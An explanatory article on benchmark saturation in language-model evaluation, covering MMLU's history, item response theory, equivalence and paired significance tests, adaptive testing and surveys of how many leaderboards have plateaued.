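# Benchmark saturation and the detection of differences in general intelligence between AI models

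## What it means for a benchmark to be saturated

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models. The score is usually the share of items a model gets right, and a leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by score. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together, and so near the highest possible score, that the scores no longer show which model is better. Many well-known language model benchmarks have become saturated within a few years of their release. The top models on a saturated benchmark may be equally capable, or the benchmark may be failing to detect a difference between them.

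### From release to replacement: MMLU

MMLU went from release to saturation in under four years. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Students gathered the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. An easy question is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. A harder one is which damaged blood vessel explains a patient's low blood calcium after thyroid surgery. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

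The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, some 46 points higher, and thought the test would likely be "an enduring and informative goalpost".

MMLU scores rose faster than forecasters expected. On a prize forecasting platform, the average forecast was 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reported in December 2021 that DeepMind's Gopher had already reached 60%. Three months later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported 67.6% for Chinchilla, a much smaller model. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, and scores then more or less stopped rising. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the leading models of early and mid-2024 from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all scored between 86% and 87%. OpenAI's newer GPT-4o scored 87.4%.

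MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. It leaves out the 5,886 MMLU questions that more than four of eight small models answered correctly, adds college-level problems, and raises the number of options from four to as many as ten. Experts checked the result. GPT-4o and its predecessor GPT-4 Turbo scored one point apart on MMLU but nine points apart on MMLU-Pro, at 72.6% and 63.7%.

That room lasted less than two years, and by early 2026 the top 15 models on MMLU-Pro all scored between 87% and 91.2%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. That January, Artificial Analysis, which tests models and publishes a combined index of their scores, removed MMLU-Pro from the index (*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*). In September it also removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, for the same reason (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

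Stanford HAI lists MMLU among the tests on which the best systems now meet or exceed the human baseline. If that baseline is the original 89.8%, the models that scored 86% or 87% during the 2024 plateau were still a few points below what was achievable on the test. They were near the ceiling, but nobody could have determined exactly where it was from the score curve.

### Why scores go flat

On a chart of the best score over time, a saturated benchmark appears as a line that rises and then levels off. The line can also level off for other reasons, and *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022), which charted the records of thousands of benchmarks, gives two. The technology may have stopped improving at the task, or researchers may have lost interest in the benchmark and stopped trying to beat the record.

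AI systems were tied for months on one of the nine tasks in GLUE, an older test of English understanding, while scoring far below people. The task, WNLI, requires working out what a pronoun refers to. In May 2019, *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reported that no system on the leaderboard could beat always giving the most common answer. The two leading models both scored 65.1%, about 30 points below the human score of 95.9%, and several developers had dismissed the task as somehow broken. By July, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reported a score of 90.4%, after several groups found a way to generate extra training data.

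Models can also tie at the bottom of a scale. Three smaller versions of GPT-3, with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0% on MMLU, about the 25% expected from guessing. On easier tests, the same family improved more steadily with size.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, build this distinction into their definition. They call a benchmark saturated only if the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the ceiling. If the scores are alike but not close to the ceiling, they call it stagnated. Their test compares models at one moment, whereas Ott and colleagues track a single record over time. The two methods can give different results, because a record may rise slowly for a year while the top five models stay within the margin of error of one another. Akhtar and colleagues also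 concede that saturation and stagnation are hard to tell apart in practice, because good estimates of the noise and the ceiling are rare.

Loss of interest and stalled technology are both unlikely explanations for MMLU's plateau in 2024. MMLU was the standard test for language models at the time, and GPT-4o gained more than 10% on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, while gaining about one point on MMLU. But saturation may not be the whole explanation. MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and most models did better on it when they answered at once than when they first wrote out their reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, writing out the reasoning raised GPT-4o's score by 19 points. Models in those years may have become much better at reasoning and only slightly better at recalling facts. In that case, some of the nine-point gap on MMLU-Pro comes from testing a different skill, and only some from the extra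 room for improvement.

### Human-level scores are a different criterion

Saturation is easy to confuse with models passing human performance, which is often announced at about the same time, but either can happen without the other. On MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues measured 34.5% for ordinary crowdworkers. GPT-3 had already beaten that score in 2020, when most of the scale above it was still empty. Four years later the leading models had bunched together at 86% to 87%, still below the expert figure. That figure was an estimate, based on the 95th percentile of real test-takers where exam statistics existed and on an "educated guess" where they did not.

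Human baselines are also unreliable for other reasons. The baseline for GLUE, 87.1, came from crowdworkers who saw brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task. Nangia and Bowman took the majority answer of five workers on each item and called the result a conservative estimate of human performance. On one task, linguistics PhD students had scored about five points higher than the crowdworkers. Another task asks whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. The models beat the workers on it by over 12 points on one measure, but the models had trained on 364,000 labelled examples of the task.

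By July 2019 the best GLUE score was 88.4, above the human score. But on a separate diagnostic set that GLUE's creators wrote to test logic and word meaning, models reached only 0.42, on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.80 for people. GLUE's creators replaced it with SuperGLUE, and within two years the top model had passed the human score there too. AI Index (2021) gives 90.3 for the top model and 89.8 for people, and warns that a higher average does not mean a higher score on every task. According to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), four of SuperGLUE's ten human scores came from other papers, including Nangia and Bowman's, and the benchmark's own team collected the other six.

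Akhtar and colleagues point out that two models can both score above the human baseline and still differ from each other by a clear margin, so none of this directly shows whether the models can still be told apart.

### General intelligence and capability parity

Most of these tests were meant to measure more than performance on their own items. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) designed *GLUE* to reward systems whose grasp of language is "not exclusive to a single task, genre, or dataset". The MMLU-Pro paper explicitly refers to measuring "general intelligence", by which it means performance on a broad range of tasks. This modest sense of the phrase leaves open whether a single general factor, in the statistician's sense, underlies the scores.

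Breadth matters because models do much better on some tasks than on others. In 2020 GPT-3 correctly answered 69% of the MMLU questions on US foreign policy and 26% of those on college chemistry. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 a Google model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

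An average can hide this unevenness completely. In the first MMLU-Pro results, the models Yi-Large and Claude 3 Sonnet were nearly level, at 58.1% and 56.8%. The subject scores tell a different story:

| | Overall | Mathematics | History | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-Large | 58.1 | 64.8 | 49.6 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.8 | 49.0 | 57.2 | 72.2 |

Someone who wanted help with algebra would have had good reason to prefer Yi-Large, and someone with questions about psychology would have had better reason to prefer the other. (Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, half a point apart on the same test, stayed within about four points of each other in all six subjects that the paper sets out.)

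People who call two models "neck and neck" often mean the stronger claim that the models have capability parity. Two models have capability parity if they are equal, within a stated margin, over a broad range of tasks, including tasks the test leaves out. The margin has to be stated because no two different models are exactly equal, and a two-point gap may be trivial for one purpose but decisive for another. Parity on tasks outside the test is harder to establish because it has to be inferred, since a benchmark score is direct evidence only about the items in the benchmark.

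### Four readings of a tie

Suppose two models both score 90% on a saturated test. There are four things this could mean.

1. The test has no room left. One model is better at the very skill the test measures, but the items are too easy to show it, or the remaining items are faulty and no model can earn the points.
2. Both models have mastered the task and are equal on it. Akhtar and colleagues stress that this is good news: if the benchmark was a valid measure, the task counts as solved.
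3. Exposure to the test has inflated the scores. The items, or close copies of them, were in the training data (this is contamination), or developers tuned their models to this kind of question.
4. The models are equal in general, which is to say they have capability parity.

Tic-tac-toe is a useful example because it is fully solved. Two players take turns marking a three-by-three grid, each trying to get three marks in a row, and two perfect players always draw. One of them might be a chess grandmaster and the other a program of a few dozen lines that can do nothing else. They are far from equal in general intelligence, but both have mastered the game and are equal at it, so the second reading is true. The game also has no room left, because more skill would not improve either player's results against the other.

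Two perfect tic-tac-toe players will draw with probability 1, whether they are equal or wildly unequal in general intelligence. Since a draw is equally likely under both hypotheses, it is not evidence for either, and a thousand more draws would add nothing. The draws do rule out a player who makes mistakes at tic-tac-toe. Similarly, when two models both score 90% on MMLU, the score sets a minimum that both have reached. It rules out a model like GPT-3, and because MMLU covers 57 subjects, it rules out much more than a draw at tic-tac-toe does.

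Memorisation shows less on a benchmark than it does in tic-tac-toe. Tic-tac-toe has only a few thousand possible positions, so a player who has memorised the right move in every one has mastered the game. MMLU's college chemistry questions are a small sample of the subject, and a model that has memorised them may know little about the rest. Inflated scores are therefore a separate possible explanation for a benchmark's saturation, though they hardly arise in tic-tac-toe.

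More than one of these readings can apply to the same tie. Two models of equal general ability can take a test with no room left, in which case their equal scores reflect their equal ability only by luck. Inflation can also affect one model and not the other. Suppose a test has 100 items and one model gets 88 right on its own knowledge. A second would get only 80 right, but its training data contained the answers to eight of the 20 it would have missed, so it also scores 88. Inflation has hidden an eight-point gap that the test had plenty of room to show. If 12 of the 100 items are faulty and no model can get them right except by accident, 88 is also the ceiling, and a third model that knows far more than either of them would get the same score.

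## Why a test that is too easy cannot separate strong models

An item can separate two models only if one of them is more likely to answer it correctly. On a very easy item, both models almost always succeed, so their chances are nearly equal even if their abilities differ greatly. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, quantifies this. Exam boards use it to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items together, based on who answered which items correctly. AI researchers have applied it with language models as the test-takers.

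### The chance of a right answer

The two-parameter model gives the probability P that a test-taker answers an item correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both measured on the same scale. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply the probability rises with ability, and exp is the exponential function. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. If a = 1, a test-taker one unit above the item's difficulty has a 73% chance of success, and a test-taker four units above it has a 98.2% chance. Only the difference between θ and b matters, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

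"Ability" here means the single quantity that best accounts for the right and wrong answers on this set of items. It does not have to be general intelligence, and researchers disagree about how well a single quantity fits AI data.

### How much one answer adds

Statisticians call the precision that an item adds to an estimate of ability its information. It equals the slope of the probability curve, squared, divided by the variance of the answer. The slope is aP(1−P) and the variance is P(1−P), which leaves:

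information = a²P(1−P)

With a = 1, the information peaks at 0.25, when P is 50%. It falls to 0.09 when P is 90%, to 0.01 when P is 99%, and to zero when success is certain. It falls because the curve flattens near the top, so extra ability hardly changes the outcome. Answers also become more predictable there, which by itself would raise the information, but the formula squares the slope, so the flattening has the larger effect.

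Information adds up across items, so one item that a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly gives about as much information as 25 items that it has a 99% chance of answering correctly. The standard error of the ability estimate, its typical error from chance, is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information.

Guessing makes this slightly worse. A three-parameter version of the model adds a minimum success rate, c, for test-takers who know nothing. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing people who work with AI, shows that this minimum multiplies an item's information by 1 − c/P. If c is 25%, as on a four-option question, an item that an AI model almost always gets right carries about a quarter less information than the simpler formula gives.

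### Two models and 500 items

Suppose two models have abilities 1 and 2, and both take a test of 500 items with a = 1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formulas for comparing their scores. A score p on n items has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). The standard error of the gap between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The table shows the expected results when every item has difficulty 1 and when every item has difficulty −3.

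| | Items at difficulty 1 | Items at difficulty −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the weaker model | 50% | 98.2% |
| Score of the stronger model | 73.1% | 99.3% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 23.1 | 1.1 |
| Standard error of the gap | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Gap, in standard errors | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Items needed for 80% power | about 66 | about 1,500 |

Researchers conventionally call a gap statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone produces a gap that large only 5% of the time. By this standard, they would detect the difference almost every time with the harder items but miss it in nearly two out of three tests with the easy ones.

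The last row shows power, the chance of detecting a real difference. The number of items needed for 80% power is (1.96 + 0.84)² times the sum of p(1−p) for the two models, divided by the square of the gap. At difficulty 1 that is 7.85 × 0.447 / 0.231², or about 66 items. At difficulty −3 the sum is much smaller, 0.0243, but the gap is only 0.0113, so about 1,500 items are needed.

Adding items helps, so test length partly determines whether the top models count as statistically alike, which is half of Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation. But harder items can separate strong models with far fewer questions. Fifty items at difficulty 1 would put these two models 2.4 standard errors apart, more than 500 items at difficulty −3 would. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items, and a small number of hard ones can provide most of the remaining information about strong models. However,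 some of the items that strong models miss are faulty.

### Unequal steps near the top

Turning the formula round gives the ability that corresponds to a score. If a = 1 and every item has difficulty b, then θ − b = ln(P/(1−P)), where ln is the natural logarithm. A percentage point represents far more ability near the top of the scale than in the middle:

| Score rises from | Rise in ability |
|---|---|
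| 50% to 51% | 0.04 |
| 90% to 91% | 0.12 |
| 95% to 96% | 0.23 |
| 98% to 99% | 0.70 |
| 99% to 100% | no finite value |

A rise in raw score from 98% to 99% represents as large a gain in ability as a rise from 50% to 67%. *GIM* (2026) introduces a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills and compares raw scores with estimated abilities for 47 model configurations. The ability scale widens the differences at the top of the leaderboard and narrows those in the middle.

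Converting scores into abilities can show that two models with similar scores differ in ability, but it adds no precision because it enlarges the errors along with the difference. On 500 items at difficulty −3, the standard error of the weaker model's ability is 0.34, compared with 0.09 on 500 items at difficulty 1.

In the extreme case, a perfect score sets a lower limit on a model's ability but no upper limit. Researchers usually estimate ability by finding the value of θ that makes the observed answers most probable. Suppose a model answers all of 100 items at difficulty −3 correctly. The probability of that result is P multiplied by itself 100 times, which comes to 0.8% for a model of ability 0, 51% for ability 2 and 97% for ability 5. The probability keeps rising towards 100% as ability increases, so the best estimate of the model's ability is infinite. The lower limit is about 0.5,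 because a model with less ability than that would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time.

Schools have the same problem with students who get everything right. Wright (1998), in *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores*, calls the ability behind a perfect score "indefinitely located" and describes eight ways of giving it a finite value. One is to subtract half a point from the perfect score. On a 100-item test, this puts the student's estimated ability 0.70 units above that of someone who made one mistake. Subtracting a third of a point instead increases the gap to 1.11 units.

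Wright considers most of the differences between these methods too small to matter. But all eight assume that the student was given a suitable test, so a student with a perfect score is probably only slightly beyond its range. That assumption is reasonable when a school chooses tests by age, but much less so when a model from 2026 takes a benchmark from 2020.

### Failing to find a difference

When researchers find no significant difference between two models, the models may be equal, or the test may have been too weak to detect a difference. A test of the 500 easy items would show no significant difference nearly two times in three for two models that would score 23 points apart on harder items.

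A claim that two models perform equally well needs support from an equivalence test. An ordinary significance test measures the evidence against the assumption that the models are equal, whereas an equivalence test measures the evidence against the assumption that they differ by at least a stated margin. The usual procedure uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the first model is better by the margin or more, and one to rule out that it is worse by that much. Together, they require the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie inside the margin. Researchers have to fix the margin before they see the results, since otherwise they could widen it until the models passed.

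The margin also needs a justification. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of five percentage points to test, pair by pair, eight models clustered at the ceiling of its measure. Its reason is that five points is unimportant for choosing a model when the gap between these models and another group was 30 to 48 points.

An equivalence test and an ordinary test for a difference can both succeed on the same data. *NOLLI* (2026) introduces a set of puzzles in English and Korean and compares each model's scores in the two languages. All 12 models that scored above the floor passed an equivalence test with a margin of ten points. For four of them, an ordinary test also detected a difference of at most 4.8 points between the languages.

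*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 1,707 published comparisons between a language model and a compressed version that is cheaper to run. In about 70% of them, the data were too weak to show either that the two models differed or that they were equal to within two points. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equal performance.

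Singh calculates that showing two models score within two points of each other on MMLU typically takes at least 2,164 items, and showing they score within one point takes four times as many. These counts are too low, because two models that really are equal would pass only about 60% of the time. The test must rule out a larger gap in either direction, so it can fail on either side. Raising the pass rate to 80% for the two-point margin would take about 3,000 items.

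These figures concern equal scores, which are common on a saturated test. Every model with an ability above about 0.9 scores at least 98% on items of difficulty −3, so any two such models are within two points of each other, however far apart their abilities are. On 5,000 of these items, models with abilities 1 and 2 would typically score 1.1 points apart, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.8 to 1.5, so they would pass an equivalence test with a two-point margin. Saturation also reduces the number of items needed to pass, because that number depends on how often the two models disagree. Two models that both score 99% can disagree on at most 2% of the items, so a few hundred items would be enough.

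The result changes if the margin is in units of ability. If both models get every item right, each could have any ability above the lower limit, so the difference between them could be of any size and no margin is wide enough. If they make a few mistakes, the interval for the difference is finite but very wide. For two models of ability 2 that get equal scores on 500 items of difficulty −3, it extends about 1.3 units in each direction.

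It would take about 270 items of difficulty 2 to show with 80% power that these two models are within half a unit of each other. With items of difficulty −3, it would take about 10,300. Each model would get about 70 of those wrong, so if 1% of the items were faulty, the roughly 100 faulty items would outnumber each model's genuine mistakes.

### Comparing answers item by item

The calculations for the two models treat their scores as independent, but usually both models have answered the same items, so researchers can compare the answers one by one. Some items are hard for both models and others are easy for both, and taking the difference on each item removes this shared variation. The higher the correlation between the models' item scores, the more precision researchers gain. By Miller's formula, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the difference if both sets of scores vary equally.

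Researchers can also have each model answer every item several times and average the results, which reduces the effect of luck. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates how much pairing and averaging help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two typical models that score about 50%, an ordinary comparison needs a gap of 11 points to reach significance. Either method alone reduces this to eight points, and using both reduces it to between two and four. Some noise always remains, because a different set of 164 problems might have suited the other model better.

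Models near the ceiling of a benchmark have much less room to improve their scores. McNemar's test (1947), the standard way to compare paired right and wrong answers, uses only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) show in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that removing every item on which two models agree leaves the strength of the evidence unchanged. They used a version of McNemar's test to detect accuracy losses as small as 0.3% in compressed models. They needed enough disagreements to do this, and a saturated benchmark produces few.

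Suppose one model makes nine mistakes on 500 items and another makes three, roughly what abilities of 1 and 2 would produce at difficulty −3. If the three mistakes are among the nine, the models' results differ on six items, and the stronger model is right on all six. Chance would produce such a one-sided result only 3% of the time, so the difference is significant, although an unpaired comparison would not detect it. If none of the mistakes overlap, the results differ on 12 items, and the stronger model is right on nine of them. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven 15% of the time, so the difference is not significant.

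The second outcome is much more likely here. All the items are equally difficult, so there is no reason to expect the models to fail on the same ones, and pairing does not help. The same is true of any test where nearly every item is trivial for both models.

Two models must disagree on at least six items for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, even if every disagreement favours the same model. A model that makes only five mistakes therefore cannot be separated from a better one in this way, even if the better one is perfect and the test has thousands of items. Having the models answer each item repeatedly can overcome this limit if the mistakes are occasional slips, because enough attempts will show which model slips more often. Repetition does not help on items that both models get right every time.

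Comparing answers item by item can still show that two models with the same score are different. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model had the same score as the original, and in 128 of those the two models got different items right. These differences show that the models are not interchangeable, but they give no reason to prefer either one.

A leaderboard compares many pairs of models at once, so some gaps will look significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models (15 pairs) on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions and concluded that claims about which model ranks higher hold up only if the analysis accounts for both the pairing of results by question and the number of comparisons. Such an analysis requires the results for each item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level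 Data Releases* (2026) reports that evaluators routinely discard these results after calculating the average, and introduces OpenEval, a public archive with more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models.

Two correct answers may also differ in quality. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tries to recover information from items that the three strongest reference models all answered correctly at the first attempt, by judging models' answers in pairs. The judgements helped predict the models' abilities on the unsaturated items, but the benefit shrank when more of the models had to answer an item correctly for it to count as saturated. Some of the information probably came from items that weaker models still got wrong.

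### How educators deal with ceilings

The simplest remedy is a longer test. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental abilities, define a test's reliability, ρ, as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between test-takers. Making a test k times as long by adding similar items raises its reliability to kρ/(1 + (k−1)ρ). If a test has a reliability of 0.3, doubling its length raises the reliability to 0.46, and making it ten times as long raises the reliability to 0.81.

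Giving strong students a harder form of the test is more efficient, for the same reason that 66 items at difficulty 1 can separate strong models as well as 1,500 items at difficulty −3. But the school has to know beforehand which students need the harder form.

Computerised adaptive testing avoids this by adjusting the difficulty during the test. The computer starts with a rough estimate of the student's ability and picks the item that gives the most information at that level. It updates the estimate after each answer and repeats the process. In the two-parameter model, an item gives the most information when its difficulty equals the student's ability, so a student who keeps answering correctly soon gets only hard items. Exam boards limit how often each item appears because, as Peh and colleagues note, an item no longer measures the same thing once it has circulated among candidates.

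Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied adaptive testing to language models. They estimated the difficulty and discrimination of the items in six benchmarks, including MMLU, from the results of 102 models. They then tested six other models at dozens of points during training. One of these, OLMo2-7B, appeared to stop improving in the last 30% of its training when measured by its accuracy on 500 random items from HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. But its estimated ability, based on 500 items that the adaptive method selected, rose steadily to the end.

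The adaptive method helped most when the test was short. Hofmann and colleagues used each model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same skill. With ten random items, predictions from accuracy were off by 20 places on average, compared with about ten for the adaptive method. With 500 items, the errors were 9.1 places for accuracy and 8.3 for the adaptive method. Much of the improvement came from the ability estimates themselves, which, unlike accuracy, account for how difficult each item is and how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones.

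An adaptive test can also stop as soon as the ranking is clear. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends the method to tasks with graded scores and keeps testing until the differences between models are statistically significant. It used 2% of the full evaluation budget, and its rankings had a Kendall's τ correlation of 0.75 with the true ones. Roughly one pair of models in eight was therefore in the wrong order, which matters to anyone who wants to separate models of similar ability.

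Adaptive testing makes better use of hard items, but it needs a supply of them. The models in Hofmann and colleagues' experiments were small, most with about seven billion parameters, and HellaSwag still had many items they could fail. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the items none of the original 102 models solved all get the same maximum difficulty. A new model that is better than all 102 reaches these items quickly, and the existing estimates give no way to choose between them. Results from stronger models can sort those items by difficulty, but once a model can solve them all, somebody has to write harder ones.

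## Surveys of leaderboards: how common saturation is and what goes with it

Leaderboards preserve years of scores, so researchers can count the benchmarks on which scores have plateaued. Ott and colleagues classified 35% of the curves of record scores over time that they studied as saturation or stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues found nearly half of their 60 benchmarks saturated. Both figures depend a good deal on how the researchers measured a plateau.

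### Record scores over time

Ott and colleagues took their data from Papers With Code, a public website that collected benchmark results from research papers. They covered 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision, across 947 tasks such as question answering. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. The team kept the progress curves with at least five results over at least a year, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks. One benchmark can have several curves because researchers may score it in more than one way. The team then used a clustering program to sort the curves by shape.

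| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then flat | 378 | 35% |
| Flat, then a late burst | 241 | 22% |

Some of the 378 flat curves may not have had their burst yet. The 241 curves with late bursts had also plateaued beforehand, and anyone who looked at them then might well have concluded that the benchmarks were finished. WNLI, the pronoun task in GLUE, had such a plateau in early 2019.

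The method also hides how high each plateau is. Different benchmarks use different units, so Ott and colleagues expressed each new record as a share of the whole rise to date:

relative improvement = (new record − previous record) / (latest record − first record)

Suppose the record on a test goes from 50% to 60%, then to 64%, then to 65%. The total rise is 15 points, so the three steps have relative improvements of 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. For the clustering, every curve was similarly stretched to run from 0 to 1.

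Either way, each curve ends at the top of its own scale. A record that goes from 84% to 94%, 98% and 99% gives exactly the same three numbers as the one above, though the benchmark above still has 35 points left to gain and this one has only one. Ott and colleagues knew this and would have preferred to set each benchmark's floor from a trivial program and its ceiling from human experts, but nobody has collected those figures for the vast majority of benchmarks. They therefore gave the flat group the double label "saturation/stagnation".

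Papers With Code was also missing most of the records. To estimate how many, the team picked 20 datasets at random, found 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited them, and read 365 of the citing papers. Fourteen of these reported a new record, which implies about 291 record-setting papers among the 7,595. The website listed 95, or about a third. Because this estimate rests on only fourteen papers, a 95% confidence interval for the website's coverage would be wide, from about a fifth to just over a half.

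Gaps of that size can change a curve's shape. Missing the latest records makes scores that are still rising look flat, and missing the middle ones makes a steady climb look like a burst. Curves also flatten when researchers lose interest in a benchmark. From 2019 onwards, a large number of the language benchmarks, across all kinds of task, had no new record or no results at all.

So the 35% is the share of curves on which the known record had stopped rising much by about 2022, and only the more popular benchmarks have curves. It is a rough upper bound on the share that had hit a ceiling, because some records are missing.

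### How closely the top five are packed

Akhtar and colleagues studied more recent benchmarks, and only ones for language models. They started with the 190 benchmarks named in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only benchmarks that had usable leaderboards and appeared in at least five reports. They then added a few from highly cited papers and others to fill gaps, such as a shortage of multilingual tests, for a total of 60. Most are tests that developers choose for announcing new models, so the results may not hold for more obscure ones.

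For each benchmark they calculated a saturation index from the scores of the first and fifth models, s₁ and s₅, and the number of items, n:

1. The standard error of each score is √(s(1−s)/√n). The ordinary formula divides by n, and this one divides by the square root of n.
2. R is the gap s₁ − s₅ divided by the standard error of the gap, which combines the two in the usual way.
3. The index is exp(−R²).

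If the first and fifth models have the same score, the index is 1. It falls to 0.37 when their scores are one of these standard errors apart and to 0.02 when they are two apart. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 (the "nearly half") reached 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

The index measures whether the top models are statistically alike but not whether they are close to the ceiling, which is the other half of Akhtar and colleagues' definition. They use the best observed score as their estimate of the ceiling, so the leading model is at the estimated ceiling whatever its score. LiveBench, a test whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that this is stagnation, but they do not report how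 many of the 29 are like LiveBench.

### What "nearly half" depends on

The square root in the first step has a large effect on the index. If the first model scores 95% and the fifth 90% on a test of 1,000 items, the formula uses the square root of 1,000, about 32, as the number of items. The standard error of the gap is then 6.6 points, R is 0.76 and the index is 0.56, which counts as moderate saturation. If all 1,000 items are counted, the standard error is 1.2 points, R is 4.3 and the index is about one hundred-millionth. An ordinary significance test would easily separate these two models.

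Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root as a compromise between counting every item and ignoring test size. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the ordinary formula the few very large ones would have tiny standard errors and an index near zero almost regardless of their scores.

They also publish the figures for five example benchmarks, which makes it possible to recalculate the index with every item counted.

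| | Items | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Gap in ordinary standard errors | Published index | Index with all items counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 8.7 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

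LiveCodeBench, a programming test, is one of the 29 saturated benchmarks, yet its first and fifth models are 2.9 ordinary standard errors apart. Luck alone would not plausibly produce a gap that large, even between the best and worst of five models, so the scores still show which of the two is better.

Counting every item and keeping the 0.7 threshold would err in the other direction and miss saturated benchmarks. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the leaders score between 98.2% and 99.2%, a gap that chance could explain. This is a very clear case of saturation, but its index drops to 0.14. Even five models of exactly equal ability would get somewhat different scores by chance. With all items counted and independent errors, their index would reach 0.7 only about one time in 40.

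Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their choices matter. When they counted all items in full, the ranking of the 60 benchmarks from least to most saturated stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks remained in the same one of their five bands. When they ignored test size altogether, the correlation was 0.88 and 23.3% stayed in the same band. Using the top three models in place of the top five gave 0.92 and 48.3%. They reply that most of the changes were between neighbouring bands and that the order is stable. (Of the five examples above, three move by two bands or more when all items count.)

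A stable order helps show which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but it gives little support to the figure of "nearly half", which counts the benchmarks above a line. Counting more of the items can only lower the index, so the 29 would shrink, though the published results do not show by how much. A more cautious finding is that the top five models were close together, by a generous standard, on about half of these 60 benchmarks. Some of those benchmarks could still separate their top models, and on some the top scores were well below the maximum.

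Akhtar and colleagues note that many leaderboards are out of date and leave out new models. The top five models on such a leaderboard may be tied even though a stronger model missing from the list would score well above them.

### Age and test size

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Among those released in the past two years, 42.9% had an index of at least 0.7, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend with age alone was not statistically significant. But when Akhtar and colleagues fitted a regression to predict the index from all the recorded properties together, age and test size were the two most consistent predictors.

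The two results are compatible. If older benchmarks tend to have more items, for example, their size would lower the index and partly hide the effect of age until the regression controlled for size. The regression accounted for 88% of the variation in the index, but some of that may be overfitting, because it used about ten properties and only 60 benchmarks.

Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually adapt their models to a fixed test and that this exposure makes scores converge, but they add that their analysis cannot identify the cause. Another explanation is that models improve every year and older tests were written to challenge weaker ones. Adaptation would mean that the scores are at least partly inflated, whereas general improvement would mean that the models have mastered the test or that it can no longer measure their progress. A correlation between saturation and a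 test's age is consistent with all of these possibilities, and retesting models on new questions is a better way to choose between them.

The finding on test size is partly built into the index, because n appears in the formula. Keep the scores of 95% and 90% and change only the number of items:

| Items | Index |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 |

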